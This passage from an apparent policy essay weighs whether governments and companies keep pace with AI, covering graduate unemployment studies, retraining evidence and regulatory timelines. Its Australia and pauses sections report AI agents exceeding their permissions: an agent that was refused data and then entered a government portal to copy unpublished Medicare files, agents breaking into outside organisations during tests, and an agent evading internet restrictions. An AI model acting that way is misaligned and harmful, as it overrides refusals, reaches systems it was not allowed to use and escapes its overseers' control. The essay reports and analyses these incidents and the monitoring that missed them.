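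"No significant rise" doesn't rule out a rise, because the survey reaches few recent graduates in any month and could easily miss a modest increase. Also, if AI started to hurt graduates in 2023, the comparison years already include some of the damage, which would make 2026 look normal. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that the pandemic makes every choice of base year difficult.

The think tank EPI's *Class of 2026* makes the related argument that AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak job market. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without degrees, and those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

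These findings can all be true, because a young person who cannot get an exposed job may take a less exposed one. In the ADP sample, exposed occupations accounted for about 57 percent of young workers' jobs in 2022. An 11 percent fall in those occupations removed about 6 percent of all young workers' jobs, and growth in less exposed occupations replaced about two thirds of that loss. Payroll records cannot show whether the people who took the less exposed jobs would otherwise have become programmers or clerks. All of these studies count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop as employed.

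### Retraining, and who can move

Governments usually design retraining programmes for people who have lost a job, but most of the young people in the gap found by the payroll study never had one.

Some of the best evidence on workers who do lose their jobs comes from the American programme for people displaced by trade, which combines training with longer unemployment benefits. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares similar workers who were accepted or rejected largely by luck, because some of the officials who decide on applications are more lenient than others. Those accepted earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period, so retraining helped people through the transition but didn't permanently raise their pay. In the hardest-hit regions, retraining also made workers more likely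 to change industry and move away.

This is encouraging, but those workers were moving into an economy where most other occupations were stable. Retraining is less worthwhile if AI reaches the new occupation a few years later. In the MIT survey of text-based tasks, AI success rates were fairly similar across very different kinds of work.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* cites a study by Manning and Aguirre (2026) of how well American workers could adapt to losing a job to AI. They scored workers on their savings, age, local job market and the range of jobs their skills would suit. Most of the workers who were highly exposed to AI scored well. About 6 million people were highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, and most were women in clerical and administrative jobs.

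The score is a prediction, since few of these people have been displaced yet. It also counts youth as an advantage, on the reasonable assumption that younger workers have longer to benefit from a new career. But a 23-year-old with no experience has little to offer a new employer, and the employment gap has appeared in that age group.

Another reason for optimism, according to Mint, is that office workers live all over the country. Those displaced by AI should find other work nearby more easily than people who lose jobs at a mine or factory, whose closure could ruin a whole town. That holds as long as employers in the same cities aren't all cutting the same jobs.

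### From proposal to duty

Deciding when a government first recognised a problem is somewhat arbitrary. The table starts from the first formal proposal, which is easy to date, but this makes governments look quicker than they were.

| Rule | Proposed | Passed | Duty applies | Time from proposal to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 8 months |
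| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act: safety duties for developers of the most capable models | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Australia: reporting of AI incidents | November 2026 | Not yet | – | – |

The European Union started regulating AI early and then slowed down. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models while the bill was under discussion. Those rules have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems proved harder to introduce, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and the EU postponed them. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters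 Into Force* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

In Kim's model of regulatory delay, moving the end of the rollout from August 2026 to December 2027 raises the burden from 1.5 to about 2.2 years without rules. This estimate is rough and depends on all of the model's doubtful assumptions, including that AI was already halfway through its spread in 2023.

New York moved much faster, with a narrower law. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, as WXXI News reports in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Even so, if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 45-fold in the 22 months New York needed. A duty to report incidents can still work after that much change because it doesn't depend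 on what the next model can do, while detailed technical requirements for a particular kind of system become outdated much faster.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The best-documented test of response time in 2026 began with a question about public spending on medicines. An OpenAI agent asked an Australian government service for data and was refused. It then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, which administers social services, and copied unpublished Medicare statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The statistics were totals, and the government believes the agent saw no personal data.

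| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this in a review of its models' activity | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, and the subject does not come up | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| By 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of an urgent review | At most 145 |

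The date of the intrusion and the detail about Altman's meeting come from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. OpenAI sent the email to a general mailbox for reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also show delays inside the government.

The intrusion went unnoticed for the first 54 of the 84 days. Services Australia did not detect it, and OpenAI found it only when it looked back through its records. If the law had required immediate reporting, the government would have learned of the intrusion on 11 August instead of 10 September, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days.

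OpenAI appears to have improved both. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this was why OpenAI had notified the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement on thirty days, though the claim rests on the company's own account of a single case. The Medicare affair had also become a scandal by then, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to act quickly.

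The Australian government reacted quickly, but its legislation is taking longer. In September the minister responsible hoped to introduce bills on AI safety before the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027. By November the plan was to introduce them in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI do vládního*. The legislation would create a regulator that could test models independently and impose penalties. Until it passes, AI companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the parliament they would welcome a duty to do so. The government's announcement did not say how it would define a model that is out of control, which will determine how much companies have to report.

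### The pauses of 2026

Laws and retraining help society keep up with AI. Companies can also slow AI down, and some did so briefly in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests, the company stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*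 (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

These pauses gave the companies time to repair their own safeguards but gave everyone else very little extra time. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 percent in two weeks, so even a complete two-week halt would have delayed progress only slightly. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, and its competitors kept working.

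Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three more lasting steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would give outsiders better information but would not slow progress by themselves. The other two steps need agreement from competitors. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

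The pauses are the first clear sign that AI companies will sometimes put a brake on capability, like the one that kept the gap manageable in the small model. The companies paused after their own systems had got out of control, which threatened them directly. They have no comparable reason to pause when young people cannot find work or a parliament needs another year to act.

### Learning, overwhelm or too early to tell

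No government discussed here has clearly reached the point of overwhelm, where more AI leads to less response. Europe comes closest, because it postponed rules on AI while the technology advanced. But the postponement could equally be a political choice to spare companies a burden, and New York and Australia were adding rules in the same period.

Evidence of learning is stronger, at least where someone could see exactly what had gone wrong. OpenAI knew which monitoring had failed and could replace it within weeks. The evidence from the job market is less definite. The gap for young workers has widened at a fairly steady rate, which is consistent with either society adjusting too slowly or AI playing only a small part.

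Sarma and colleagues write that workforce policy can respond to observed market effects such as displacement. The debate over young workers shows a risk of waiting for such effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the employment gap in August 2025, and more than a year later economists with millions of records still disagree about its cause. If a government waits to learn the cause before acting, several years of graduates could go without help.

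A government could instead choose measures that would help whether the cause is AI, remote work or a weak economy. Paying part of a young worker's first-year wages would offset some of the cost of training them in all three cases. Mint recommends that companies keep hiring young people but give them less routine work, more practice in judgment and faster moves between departments. The advice is sensible for the economy as a whole, but each company has a reason to let its competitors do the training and hire experienced people later, so a subsidy might be necessary.
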